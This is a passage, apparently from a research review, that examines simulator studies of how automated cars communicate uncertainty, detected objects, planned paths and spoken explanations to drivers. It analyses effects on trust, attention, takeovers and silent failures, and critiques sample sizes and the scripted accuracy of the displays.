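In another simulator study reported in the thesis, Kunze compared the heartbeat with a "peripheral awareness display", which drivers could notice without looking directly at it. It used cockpit lights, and the seat vibrated at the highest level of uncertainty. Drivers glanced at this display less and found it less effortful than the heartbeat, while the benefits for trust and driving performance remained. This suggests that the heartbeat's extra workload came mainly from where the information appeared and how people had to read it. Other researchers have tried to solve the same problem by showing uncertainty on the windscreen, as in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024).

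### Separate readings for separate functions

A single confidence level can't show which part of the driving is in doubt. The car might be uncertain about the lane markings but still able to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. People who see only an overall reading may distrust the speed control as well as the steering, and may stop using the speed control even though it works well.

*Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (2019), also from Kunze's research, tested displays that gave separate uncertainty readings for different driving functions. The displays helped less experienced drivers most with takeovers. Two explanations are plausible, though both are conjecture. Experienced drivers may already be able to tell from the road which part of the driving is likely to go wrong. For example, they may infer from a faded lane marking that the steering is uncertain,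 which a novice would learn from the display. They may also take over well without help, which would leave less room for improvement.

According to the interviews, added workload was a major obstacle to these benefits. Several readings take longer to interpret than one, and the driver has to work out what each means for the next few seconds. An experienced driver would do this extra work but learn little new, which may also help explain why novices gained more.

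Kunze and colleagues designed augmented-reality cues, graphics overlaid on the driver's view of the road, to make separate readings easier to take in. Markings along the lane showed uncertainty about steering, and bars across the road ahead showed uncertainty about speed control. The researchers made low, medium and high versions of each using 11 visual features, such as colour, size, transparency and flashing.

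Forty-six people then sorted the images by urgency. Colour hue produced the most consistent order, with average scores of 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed control, where 1 meant a fully consistent order. Pattern coarseness scored only 0.75 and 0.52. Participants also liked the cues based on colour and animation. But they sorted the images on a desktop screen and did not drive, so the experiment could not show whether the cues would improve a takeover or distract the driver.

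The researchers asked about "urgency" because people in a pilot study had struggled with "uncertainty" and "reliability". Any display of this kind can be misunderstood. A driver may read a red bar as an instruction to act now, when the designer meant only that the car is less sure than usual. Someone who takes control at every red bar would intervene needlessly, and a test in which people put colours in order would not reveal this misunderstanding.

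### Telling drivers what the problem is

Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Trustworthy Automation*, compared a confidence display with icons that pointed out a problem in the scene. Their 10 participants watched videos on a tablet in a moving simulator until the car handed back control. All the displays gave a countdown and beeps, starting 5 seconds before the handover, and the researchers varied what else appeared:

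- nothing more;
- a face that smiled, looked neutral or frowned to show the car's confidence;
- a general hazard icon near the location of the problem;
- a specific icon, such as one for roadworks or an unpredictable vehicle;
- the face and the specific icon together.

Each participant went through six handovers with each display. Some handovers involved a fixed obstacle, some a vehicle behaving strangely, and some no immediate danger. When there was an obstacle, the car handed over control 2 seconds before reaching it, or about 30 metres away at the simulator's usual speed.

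The specific icon did best overall, followed by the general icon, the combined display, the face alone and the basic display. Drivers found the reason for the handover fastest with the specific icon. Adding the face to it slowed the search slightly, which the researchers attributed to clutter. In handovers involving another moving vehicle, drivers who had seen only the face braked and accelerated harder than those with the other displays.

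It is too early to conclude that confidence displays generally make people anxious. Rezvani and colleagues concluded that expressing the car's confidence affected drivers adversely and made them uneasy, but the face still ranked above the basic display overall. They tested only 10 people and did not report whether the differences between displays were statistically significant, so neighbouring displays in the ranking could easily change places in another sample. Kunze's participants did not report significantly more frustration with the heartbeat display, and their own heart rates did not rise with it.

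The specific icon nevertheless has an advantage, because someone looking up from a video has only a few seconds, and an icon showing roadworks on the left saves them from searching the whole scene. However, the car can only draw that icon if it has detected the roadworks. If it hasn't, the display shows an empty road, which may reassure the driver. The same participants spent more time watching videos when they had the hazard icons, which Rezvani and colleagues attributed to greater trust in those displays. Helldin's drivers similarly looked away more with the bars.

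### What happens when the signal is wrong

The researchers in these experiments knew what would happen and programmed the display accordingly, a weakness that larger samples would not fix. In Kunze's main experiment, the heartbeat was at its fastest for 40 seconds before the only failure. In Rezvani's, the car always identified the hazard correctly and gave the full 5-second warning. By contrast, the failure monitors in the previous section often miss failures or give less than 2 seconds of warning, and they raise many false alarms.

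At the 1% false alarm rate in the earlier invented example, a driver would see the displayed heartbeat speed up falsely about a hundred times, on average, before a failure. Kunze's participants drove for 20 minutes, so they had no time to get used to such a display and start ignoring it.

Missed failures are a different danger, because drivers may be less attentive with a calm display than with none. Suppose that a display adds 1.1 seconds to the minimum time to collision when it warns of a failure, roughly the gain in the heartbeat experiment. Suppose also that it takes away L seconds when it stays calm during a failure. If it warns of a share d of failures, its average effect is:

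average effect = 1.1 × d − L × (1 − d)

If L is also 1.1 seconds, the display must warn of more than half of all failures to help on average. The probe described earlier had its weakest result, about 50%, on DriveTransformer. If L is only 0.3 seconds, warning of about 22% would be enough. This calculation ignores false alarms, and an average can hide a few crashes. Still, it shows why researchers need to measure the loss when the car fails without a warning, which none of these experiments reported.

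None of the four main comparisons varied the accuracy of the signal either. Beller and colleagues varied how reliable the automation was, but not how reliably the face predicted its failures. These are separate, since a car that fails often can still give good warnings. *Feeling Uncertain* comes a little closer. Its 14 drivers wore a belt that vibrated in the direction of an approaching vehicle. When simulated rain or fog in a tunnel made the sensors less precise, the vibration swept back and forth to show that the system could not determine which lane the vehicle was in. Drivers understood and used this signal, but it always represented the sensors' uncertainty accurately.

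Kunze's thesis describes an experiment outside driving that did vary accuracy. Participants monitored eight gauges with automated aids. Seven aids were always right, and the eighth was right either always or 70% of the time. The researchers told participants how reliable the eighth aid was and which kind of error it made. False alarms made people less willing to agree with it when it signalled a problem, while misses made them less willing to accept its indication that all was well. The errors also somewhat reduced people's use of the seven perfect aids. Drivers would have a harder task, because a car's manufacturer may not know the error rate and cannot easily explain it for every kind of road.

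The scripted results are most relevant to problems that a car can forecast well. Fog and snow develop gradually, affect the sensors in known ways and are visible to the driver, so a display based on them could give a long and fairly dependable warning. MEDIATOR's forecasts of unsuitable roads are similar. Misreading a pedestrian on a clear day is much harder to forecast. Drivers in both Kunze's and Rezvani's experiments also received a takeover request or countdown, so the results do not show whether a confidence display alone would make someone intervene in a silent failure.

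A better test would use the same drive with several versions of the display, including one that sometimes showed low confidence for no reason and one that showed no drop in confidence before a failure. Participants would need to drive long enough to learn how far they could rely on each version, and there would need to be more of them than in most of these early experiments. A later experiment had enough participants, with 215, and studied drivers who were watching a video when they had to intervene.

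## An uncertainty display for drivers who are watching videos

A Level 3 driver may watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, so an uncertainty display has to compete with the film for the driver's attention. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues studied this problem in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*. Their 215 participants sat in a car inside a simulator and watched short documentaries while a 180-degree screen showed the road going by. The documentaries were slightly transparent and overlaid on the road ahead to imitate a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view.

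The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups:

- video only (55 people);
- an uncertainty display, made of wing-shaped bars beside the video that grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose (52 people);
- interruption, in which the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the sound continued (54 people);
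- both together, so that the bars gave some warning before the picture disappeared (54 people).

All participants saw the same 14-minute drive, which the researchers had filmed from an ordinary car driven by a person. It ran from a city centre along a highway and into the suburbs, where a pedestrian seemed about to cross without looking. To give participants a reason to watch the road, the researchers added signs to the film and asked them to press a button whenever they noticed one. They also told participants to expect a quiz about the documentaries, but to put the signs first.

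The bars came from ratings by 18 experts, because no software was driving and there was no real confidence level to display. The experts watched the film and turned a mouse wheel to rate each moment from stable to unstable. Some judged the traffic, and others judged how hard it would be for a machine to perceive the scene, or for a machine or a person to make decisions in it. The bars therefore showed roughly how difficult the drive looked to experts, which may differ a good deal from a real car's confidence. Advani and colleagues, for example, found that a planner often failed in scenes that looked ordinary.

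### How long people watched the video

An eye tracker recorded where people looked, and 209 of them produced usable data. The last column in this table comes from subtracting the second average from the first:

| Group | Average time looking at the video area | During low or medium uncertainty | During high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 seconds | 430 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Bars | 512 seconds | 465 seconds | 46 seconds |
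| Interruption | 376 seconds | 352 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Both | 355 seconds | 332 seconds | 23 seconds |

Compared with video alone, interruptions cut viewing by a statistically significant 97 seconds, and interruptions with bars cut it by a statistically significant 119 seconds. People who had the bars but no interruptions watched for 39 seconds longer than the video-only group, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The data are compatible with anything from 48 seconds less viewing to 126 seconds more.

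The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the bars drew attention away from the road. The evidence is much better that they were a poor substitute for interruptions, since people with only the bars watched the videos for 135 seconds longer than the interruption group did.

About four-fifths of the reduction came while the video was playing normally, so it did not happen only because a blank picture gives people less to watch. However, every group included someone who looked at the video for less than a minute in total and someone who looked at it for more than 11 minutes, so the interruptions did not work on everybody.

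### What the heatmaps showed over time

To see when the groups diverged, the researchers combined each group's gaze into a heatmap, a coloured overlay that showed where people were looking at each moment, and played the four heatmaps side by side. The heatmaps looked much the same for the first 80 seconds, until the car stopped at a red light.

After that, both groups with interruptions began to alternate between the video and the road. They kept glancing up at the traffic at regular intervals even after the video had returned. The researchers called these glances "echoes". They were easiest to see on the highway, where interruptions were less frequent, and seemed strongest in the group that also had the bars.

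People who had only the bars tended to keep looking at the video. They were slower to look at other road users, street signs and the road through a bend, and the delay grew during the drive. They were noticeably late to look at the pedestrian near the end. People who had both bars and interruptions looked up sooner than those who had only interruptions, and were more likely to keep watching the pedestrian when the video came back.

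These observations are weaker evidence than the viewing times. The lead researcher made them by watching the heatmaps repeatedly in slow motion, with each group's display visible, and the paper reports no statistical test of them. The apparent benefit of adding bars to interruptions depends almost entirely on these observations, because average viewing time differed by only 22 seconds between the group with interruptions alone and the group with both (p = 0.90).

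The button presses don't confirm the patterns either. The groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they noticed or how quickly they responded, although a group that neglected the road should have missed more signs. The paper gives identical test results for both measures, so one set is probably a copying error.

The interruptions did not noticeably worsen the experience. The median usability score was about 56 out of 100 in all four groups, and quiz results did not differ significantly between them. People might be less patient if a car interrupted their videos on every commute.

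### Watching the gauge in place of the traffic

A driver who has a confidence gauge may check it instead of the road, as Helldin's drivers may have done. This is easier when the bars are right beside the video, and a green bar seems like permission to keep watching. But if the car signaled for help, a driver who had relied on the bars would have to work out from scratch where the other vehicles were.

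This explanation is plausible, but the data give it only limited support. The researchers did not report how long people looked at the bars, so nobody can tell whether glances at the bars replaced glances at the road. The eye tracker also could not distinguish someone watching the video from someone looking through it at the road behind it, so the researchers assumed that anyone looking in that direction was watching the video.

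People seem to have largely ignored the bars. If they had used them as a substitute for watching the road, they should have relaxed when the bars were green and looked up when they turned red. They did watch the video for 36 seconds longer than the video-only group during low or medium uncertainty, but this difference was not significant. When uncertainty was high, they watched for about as long as the video-only group, and the heatmaps suggested that their gaze was often most concentrated at those times.

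Gerber and colleagues' explanation fits this better. They suggest that the bars were only a soft suggestion, so people had to decide for themselves whether to stop watching something they enjoyed, whereas an interruption makes that decision for them. People judge risk poorly when doing two things at once, so they may have put off looking up.

People may also not have noticed the bars change, a risk Kunze had identified in earlier displays. Placing the bars at the edge of the video was meant to prevent this, but may not have been enough.

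Experience could matter too. Kunze's drivers, who did look up more when the heartbeat quickened, had practised emergency manoeuvres beforehand. In the Australian drive, the bars turned red several times without the car making a mistake, so participants had little reason to think red meant danger.

### Whether the interruptions needed to be well timed

People paid most of the extra attention to the road between interruptions, so the timing of the interruptions may not have mattered much. The researchers suggest the message may have reminded people they were still responsible for being ready to drive. If so, interrupting the video every few minutes might provide much of the same benefit without the car having to estimate its own confidence.

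The experiment can't show whether the uncertainty information contributed anything beyond a reminder, because no group had interruptions at fixed or random times. The researchers considered a regular schedule but rejected it because they wanted the interruptions to depend on uncertainty.

The answer matters most for silent failures, which may never trigger an interruption based on low confidence. A habit of looking up might still help the driver catch them, though it would work better for hazards that develop over several seconds than for ones that appear between two glances.

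### An alert before the takeover request

Gerber and colleagues did not measure takeover performance. Their participants had to stay ready to drive, but a recorded film cannot respond to steering or braking, and the paper reports no takeovers. The researchers say they do not know whether the extra glances would make a takeover safer. Finding out would require several measurements. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), for instance, separates reaction time, the driver's own rating of the takeover and objective measures of its quality.

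*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) looked more directly at the moment of takeover. It tested an alert that told drivers to prepare before the takeover request came. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze who studied the heartbeat display.) Sixty people took part in an online simulation that compared scenarios with and without the alert, using different traffic conditions and distracting activities.

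Participants rated the scenarios with the alert higher for notice time, preparedness and warning effectiveness. They also understood the reason for the takeover request better and found its timing more appropriate. The alert made it only modestly easier to switch tasks, and heavily distracted people still found switching hard. Trust, fatigue and stress had less influence when people received the alert, which suggests that an early warning might help drivers in a poor state take over.

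Some of these results are unsurprising, since a driver who gets an extra warning has more notice almost by definition. Drivers may also feel prepared when they are not, and an online simulation cannot show whether someone would check the next lane and steer safely in a moving car.

The alert was also easier to use than the Australian bars because it came shortly before a takeover request, which gave the driver a clear reason to act on it. The bars rose and fell throughout the drive, and the driver had to judge what they meant.

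### Reliability information and advance notice

A display could show how reliable the automation is and let drivers infer what to do, or it could tell them what to do directly. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (Tinga, Cleij and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches in an online simulation. It tested four displays, using each approach with and without advance notice of changes.

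*HMI Functional Requirements* (van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2021), a report from the MEDIATOR project, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Sixteen people who had used partly automated cars each watched four simulated five-minute drives over Microsoft Teams. The reliability display had a face whose expression and colour showed how certain the automation was. The task display used symbols, such as an eye for "watch the road" and a phone to show that the driver could use one. When people got advance notice, they also saw the next level, the time left before the change and the reason for it, such as roadworks.

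The researchers calculated reliability from the road conditions:

reliability = road type + 0.2 if markings are present + 0.2 if there are no roadworks + 0.2 if there is no fog

Road type added 0.4 for a highway, 0.2 for a rural road and nothing for a city street. A clear highway therefore scored 1, and a foggy city street with visible markings and no roadworks scored 0.4. The automation could still drive at every level that occurred, so the drives included no takeovers.

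Participants thought aloud as they watched. The researchers classified each relevant remark as noticing something, understanding it or anticipating what would come next, and marked it correct or incorrect. People made more correct remarks about upcoming changes when they had advance notice and when they saw reliability information instead of instructions. The task display caused more misunderstandings. One participant approaching a city expected to have to take over, even though the phone symbol meant the car would keep driving.

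The questionnaire results were more mixed. People rated the reliability display as more usable, but the task display made it clearer what they should be doing and when to take over. None of the four displays was a clear favourite. Some people liked having less on the screen, while others valued knowing what was coming. Many also expected a sound when the automation became less reliable.

Think-aloud remarks are good evidence of which symbols people notice and misread. They are less useful for measuring the benefit of advance notice, because when a display shows upcoming roadworks, people can make a correct remark about the future by repeating what it shows. Practice may also have helped, because participants always saw the version with advance notice immediately after the same display without it, so they already knew the basic symbols.

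Tinga and colleagues concluded that advance notice helped people understand coming changes without causing information overload or overreliance. But the participants only watched the drive and talked about it, and the researchers assessed overreliance with a questionnaire. A person watching a film might never notice the symbols, as may have happened with the Australian bars. The follow-up, *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness* (2023), found that people understood a later design well and with little effort, but the researchers still wanted to test it in driving simulators and on the road.

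## Pictures and words that explain the car, and what happens when they are wrong

The faces and bars in earlier experiments showed drivers how uncertain the car was, but not which pedestrian or vehicle it was uncertain about. A more detailed display can overlay what the software has detected on the driver's view of the road, or state why the car is braking. The driver can compare that with the scene and might notice the car's mistake. But a more detailed display can also be wrong in more ways, and a driver who can't see the error may be worse off than one with no display.

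### Drawing the car's processing over the road

At Ulm University in Germany, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, compared pictures of three steps in a car's processing. They filmed a drive through a busy city centre from the passenger seat and added graphics to imitate a display covering the windscreen:

- detection: colours over the objects a neural network had recognised, with red for pedestrians and cyclists, blue for vehicles and yellow for signposts;
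- prediction: a circle above each person, whose colour showed whether a second network expected them to cross, and arrows along the expected paths of other vehicles;
- planning: arrows along the car's own path.

The 216 participants, all in the United States, watched the video online and imagined they were riding in an automated car. Each saw one of eight versions, which covered every combination of the three steps, including none. Working networks produced the detections and the predictions about pedestrians, so the graphics flickered and were sometimes wrong. The researchers drew the arrows by hand.

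People who saw the planned path trusted the car less than those who did not, with averages of 3.11 and 3.54 on a five-point scale. Predictions made the video more mentally demanding, raising the average workload rating from 9.89 to 12.40 out of 20. People who saw predictions also gave the car a lower rating for recognising every pedestrian perfectly (4.51 out of 7, compared with 5.65 from the others) and rated its steering slightly lower, although everyone had watched the same drive.

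Overall situation awareness did not differ significantly between the versions. People rated on a questionnaire how well they thought they had followed the scene, which is a weaker test than stopping the video and asking them what was around the car.

Colley and colleagues concluded that people who saw no graphics trusted the car too much. These people probably knew little about how such a car works, yet they rated it at least as highly as those who had seen its networks' output flicker and contain mistakes. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how good the car was, so it can't show that the trust was excessive. The networks also used only a single phone camera, whereas an automated car may combine cameras with radar and lidar. People who rated the car lower may have judged these networks correctly but underestimated a better-equipped car.

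### A planned path that raised trust

A year later, Colley and mostly new co-authors got the opposite result in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023). They first looked for the best way to draw a path that becomes less certain further ahead. They showed each of 280 people one of 13 versions of a two-minute simulated city drive. Twelve versions drew paths as a line, a double line or a widening cone, which could turn from blue to red or fade out as certainty fell. The other version showed no paths.

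None of the twelve differed significantly from the plain version in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. According to the paper's abstract, colour conveyed uncertainty best, but the experiment produced no clear winner. The researchers chose a coloured line for their next experiment partly because of earlier work, including Kunze's sorting task, in which participants ordered colours more consistently than other features.

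The second experiment used nearly seven minutes of real footage from a prototype with cameras, radar and lidar. Software calculated where other vehicles would probably go and what path the car should take. The 238 participants saw the car's path, the other vehicles' paths, both or neither.

This time people trusted the car more when they saw its planned path. Their average trust rating was 3.71 with the path and 3.41 without it. People who saw predictions for other vehicles rated the car's steering and speed control higher, which also reversed the earlier result. Mental workload and overall situation awareness did not change significantly, although people who saw the planned path felt they understood the situation slightly better. According to the abstract, perceived safety also improved, but the difference was not statistically significant.

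The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the reversal. The first showed a crowded city centre and graphics with visible mistakes. In the second, the prototype had better sensors, and several participants wrote that they were astonished by how good the predictions were. If trust fell with the poor display and rose with the good one, people may have been using the graphics to judge the car's ability, as a supervisor should. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied the quality of the graphics alone. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether trust matches ability would require comparing cars of different known ability.

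The planned path in the second experiment had a further problem. A person drove the prototype during filming and the software calculated its plan afterwards, so the line on the road showed what the planner would have done rather than what the driver chose to do. The researchers thought the differences were minor, and no participant mentioned any. Even so, the line did not faithfully explain the driving that people watched, and a supervisor would need to see the path the car is about to follow.

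### Checking the display against the road

A picture of the car's processing can reveal a mistake only if the driver has something to compare it with. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, studied this with 28 people in Ulm's driving simulator. The car drove itself along a two-lane rural road at up to 100 km/h, in fog that limited visibility to 50 metres, and pulled out four times to overtake a slower vehicle. Its radar could detect vehicles that the fog hid from the driver. The researchers told participants to brake to cancel the manoeuvre whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

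Half the participants had a bird's-eye view of the road and its traffic on the centre screen. Half of those with the view, and half of those without it, met oncoming traffic during the drive, which made four groups of seven people. Drivers with both could watch a vehicle approach on the screen and then see it come out of the fog when they expected it. Drivers with the view but no traffic saw an empty lane on the screen throughout, which would have looked the same if the radar had been unable to detect anything in it.

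The group that could check the display cancelled 18% of its overtaking manoeuvres, or about 5 of 28. The other three groups cancelled 68% on average, or about 19 of 28, and did not differ significantly from one another. The bird's-eye view did not reassure drivers who could not check it, and they trusted the car less than drivers who did not have it.

Drivers needed to check the display before the car pulled out. If an oncoming vehicle was also travelling at 100 km/h, the two vehicles would cover the last 50 metres between them in 0.9 seconds, too little time to compare the screen with the road and react. Woide and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the bird's-eye view on throughout the drive, so that drivers learn what it can detect before they have to depend on it.

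The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only seven people. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect of view and traffic runs from almost no reduction in cancellations to a very large one. The researchers had usable eye-tracking data from only eight people, too few to establish whether the groups used the screen differently.

### Why fewer takeovers can be a bad result

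Woide and colleagues wanted drivers to leave the automation switched on, so they counted fewer cancellations as a success. This was right in their simulator, because the car never made a mistake and cancelling meant braking sharply and pulling back in behind the slower vehicle, which is itself risky.

If the radar had missed an oncoming vehicle, the screen would have shown an empty lane, and in the fog the driver could not have told this from a safe manoeuvre until it was too late. Drivers who had learned to rely on the screen would presumably have cancelled about as rarely as before, letting the car go ahead 82% of the time, compared with 32% for the more suspicious groups. Those groups' suspicion would have protected them here, even though it had nothing to do with whether a particular manoeuvre was safe.

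Whether the lower cancellation rate is an improvement overall depends on how often the car is wrong. Suppose that a share q of its overtaking manoeuvres is unsafe, that a needless cancellation has a cost of c, and that going ahead with an unsafe manoeuvre has a cost of C. If reliance on the display reduces cancellations by 50 percentage points for safe and unsafe manoeuvres alike, drivers benefit on average only when:

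(1 − q) × c > q × C

If going ahead with an unsafe manoeuvre is 10,000 times as bad as a needless cancellation, the display helps only if fewer than about 1 manoeuvre in 10,000 is unsafe. A driver can't establish a rate that low by watching the fog. Even a display that misses 14% of oncoming vehicles has about a 1 in 20 chance of correctly showing all of the first 20 that a driver sees.

A useful display would make drivers cancel fewer safe manoeuvres and more unsafe ones. Researchers can measure the second effect only if the simulated car sometimes fails, as it does in the silent-failure experiments in the next section.

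### Telling the driver what the car is doing, or why

Spoken words can carry the same information as pictures without making the driver look at a screen. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) describes a Stanford University study that tested spoken messages with 64 students. The students drove a simulated 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead") and a third group both, while a fourth group heard no message.

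Students who heard only the action drove worst, going over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times, the fewest of the four groups. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing.

This is modest evidence for the combined message. The researchers found no significant effect on the other five measures they recorded, which were collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs and driving time. Testing six measures raises the chance that at least one will differ by luck, so researchers often use a stricter threshold, which here would be a p-value of about 0.008. The reported statistics for road-edge excursions correspond to a p-value of about 0.011, slightly above that threshold.

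The students' preferences did not match their driving. Those who heard a reason rated the car more highly on qualities such as intelligence and reliability. Students who heard only the reason felt most comfortable, while those who heard both messages had more negative feelings even though they drove most safely. (The paper's emotion scores run the wrong way for the scoring method it describes, so the finding about feelings relies on the researchers' account of its direction.) A manufacturer that chose messages by asking customers what they liked might therefore reject the combination with the best driving results.

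Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel the car was in charge, so they became passive and steered less carefully. They think the combined message was unpleasant because it gave people more to process in a hurry. The message about the action may also have been a distraction, since a driver can already tell that the car is braking. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

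The students were steering, so the number of times they left the road measures their own driving, not whether they could catch the car's mistakes. A supervisor could catch an error in the car's reasoning from "Obstacle ahead" by looking up and seeing an empty road, but not from "Car is braking", which would be true even if the car braked for nothing. A message like "Obstacle ahead" would have helped the driver in Motional's test car who wrongly blamed a traffic cone. But in the Stanford simulator there was always a real hazard, so every message was true.

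### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, deliberately gave people false explanations. They recruited 232 people in the United States, with an average age of about 24, and showed them short videos of a simulated automated car. Each explanation appeared on the dashboard and was also spoken aloud. It had two parts, what the car was doing and why, and the researchers made three versions for every scenario. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the versions were:

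- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road";
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road";
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

The researchers based the scenarios on situations that often lead to crashes. In one, an object fell off the vehicle ahead on a highway at night. In others, the car skidded on a wet road, was cut off by a driver turning from the wrong lane, or had to find a stop sign hidden in the dark. The scenarios also included routine manoeuvres such as parallel parking. Each person watched 27 videos, with three versions of each of nine scenarios. The driving was identical in all three versions, and the car drove safely and legally in every scenario the researchers analysed.

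| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People had less confidence in a car's driving when it gave bad explanations, even though it drove well. Their confidence fell by about 1.5 points when only the reason was wrong and by 2.3 points when the action was wrong too. All the differences between versions were statistically significant. When the explanation described a wrong action, confidence was about 0.45 points lower if that action would have made the car crash.

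Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the driving, but that reaction may have been reasonable. If the explanation is faithful and it calls a pedestrian a cyclist, the car has misidentified someone in the road. It may brake correctly this time and still predict the wrong path for the next person. Uber's software made a similar error before the Tempe crash.

If a separate program writes a plausible explanation after the decision, the same error may reveal nothing about the driving. This matters to a supervisor, who hears the explanation before knowing how the manoeuvre will end. Suppose that a car mishandles 1 situation in 100, and that its explanations are wrong in half of those situations but in only 5% of the others. A wrong explanation then raises the probability of a mistake from 1% to about 9%, which is a good reason to cover the brake. But if explanations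 are wrong in 5% of situations whether or not the car is making a mistake, the probability stays at 1%, and a wrong explanation gives the supervisor no reason to take over.

Participants could not know which kind of explanation they were getting. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could add separate indicators to reassure passengers that the car can still drive adequately when its explanation is wrong. That would make sense if a program independent of the driving system produced the explanations, but if the explanations faithfully reflect the car's reasoning, the reassurance could persuade a supervisor to ignore a real warning. CW-Net, which Kenny and colleagues built to make a planner's reasons readable, can also misclassify a situation, as a later section explains.

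The experiment probably exaggerates how strongly people would react in an ordinary car. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, far more than a manufacturer would probably accept. Participants also saw each scenario with both true and false explanations, which made the errors easy to notice. They only imagined being in the car when they chose whether to rely on it or take control. Their general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly over the session, although afterwards they felt they understood the reasons for such vehicles' decisions less well.

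The drop in reliance also depended on people noticing the errors, which was easy with a pedestrian in plain view. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study, outside driving, in which non-experts tended to believe wrong AI explanations. A driver in thick fog would also have trouble spotting a wrong explanation, because "Braking, a vehicle is approaching" sounds equally convincing whether or not the vehicle exists. Wrong explanations may therefore reduce reliance when people can check them, but leave it unchanged or even increase it when they can't.

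People were also less willing to rely on the car when they thought a situation could cause serious harm, but more willing when they thought it was difficult to drive in. The researchers suggest that people doubted they could do better than the car in the hardest situations. Relying on the car more in difficult situations would be risky for a Level 2 driver, who has to watch most carefully when the car is most likely to fail. However, scenarios that seemed harmful also tended to seem difficult, so the two effects are hard to separate.

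### Attitudes and predictions

Most of this evidence is about attitudes. Both of Colley's papers and Kaufman's used only questionnaires that people answered after watching videos. Woide and Koo also recorded what people did at the controls, but in both simulators the automation was always right.

No participant in the five papers was asked to predict an error. The closest measure was a question in both of Colley's papers about whether it was clear what the car would do next. Showing the planned path made no significant difference to the answers in the 2022 paper and raised the average from 4.90 to 5.10 in the 2023 paper. A person can be sure that the car will brake and be wrong, so these answers don't measure how well people predicted the car's next action.

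Near the end of the 2022 video, a parked vehicle pulls out into traffic. The researchers could have run a direct test by pausing just beforehand and asking whether the automated car would slow down. Kaufman and colleagues found that in three of their original 27 scenarios, the car had exceeded the speed limit, crossed the centre line in a turn or failed to yield properly. They excluded these because they needed faultless driving to isolate the effect of the explanations. Those clips could have shown whether an accurate explanation helps people notice bad driving or makes them more likely to excuse it.

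## Displays for failures that come without a warning

In most of the experiments described so far, the automation either drove safely or warned the driver before it failed. In a silent failure, it makes a mistake without warning the driver. For example, if the software does not detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, the car keeps its speed and course and issues no takeover request. The supervisor has to notice and correct the mistake without help.

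In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) staged this failure and five others in a driving simulator at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). They tested whether drivers would cope better if they could see what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both.

### Why a missing box can reveal what a gauge cannot

A confidence gauge can stay high during a silent failure because it often depends on the same faulty perception as the driving. A display of what the car has detected is more useful here because the driver can check it against the road. If the display normally draws a box around every pedestrian, and someone is crossing the road without one, the driver can see the mistake even though the software registers no error.

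A drawing of the planned path can expose the same failure if the line runs straight through a person.

This argument is based on how the displays work, and Wang and colleagues did not test it directly. They left confidence scores off their displays to avoid overloading drivers, and compared showing the pictures with showing no display.

### Six failures in one drive

The researchers recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all of whom owned a car with driver-assistance features or said they were familiar with them. The drivers sat in a moving simulator and supervised a Level 2 car on a loop of city streets. Graphics overlaid on the view ahead imitated a head-up display. Each driver had one of four versions:

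- no graphics;
- detected objects, with labelled boxes in yellow for signs and traffic lights, blue for pedestrians, and red for vehicles and obstacles;
- the planned path, drawn as a green line reaching 3 to 5 seconds ahead, with shading to show the margin for braking and steering;
- both the boxes and the path.

Half the drivers with each version drove by day and half at night, which left only six people in each combination.

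In three of the failures, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, or roadworks blocking the way. In the other three, trees and fences at a junction, an advertising board on a bend, or a parked vehicle hid the hazard at first. The hazard, or a clue such as the parked vehicle, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. During each failure, the car gave no alarm, and the researchers left out the box that should have marked the hazard, drew the planned path through the hazard, or did both.

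The simulator registered a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down. It then paused while the driver answered questions about situation awareness, trust and safety.

### What the displays changed

Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures (186 of the 218 in the paper's summary), with an average of 1.1 seconds left. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288, and the main text doesn't account for the rest.

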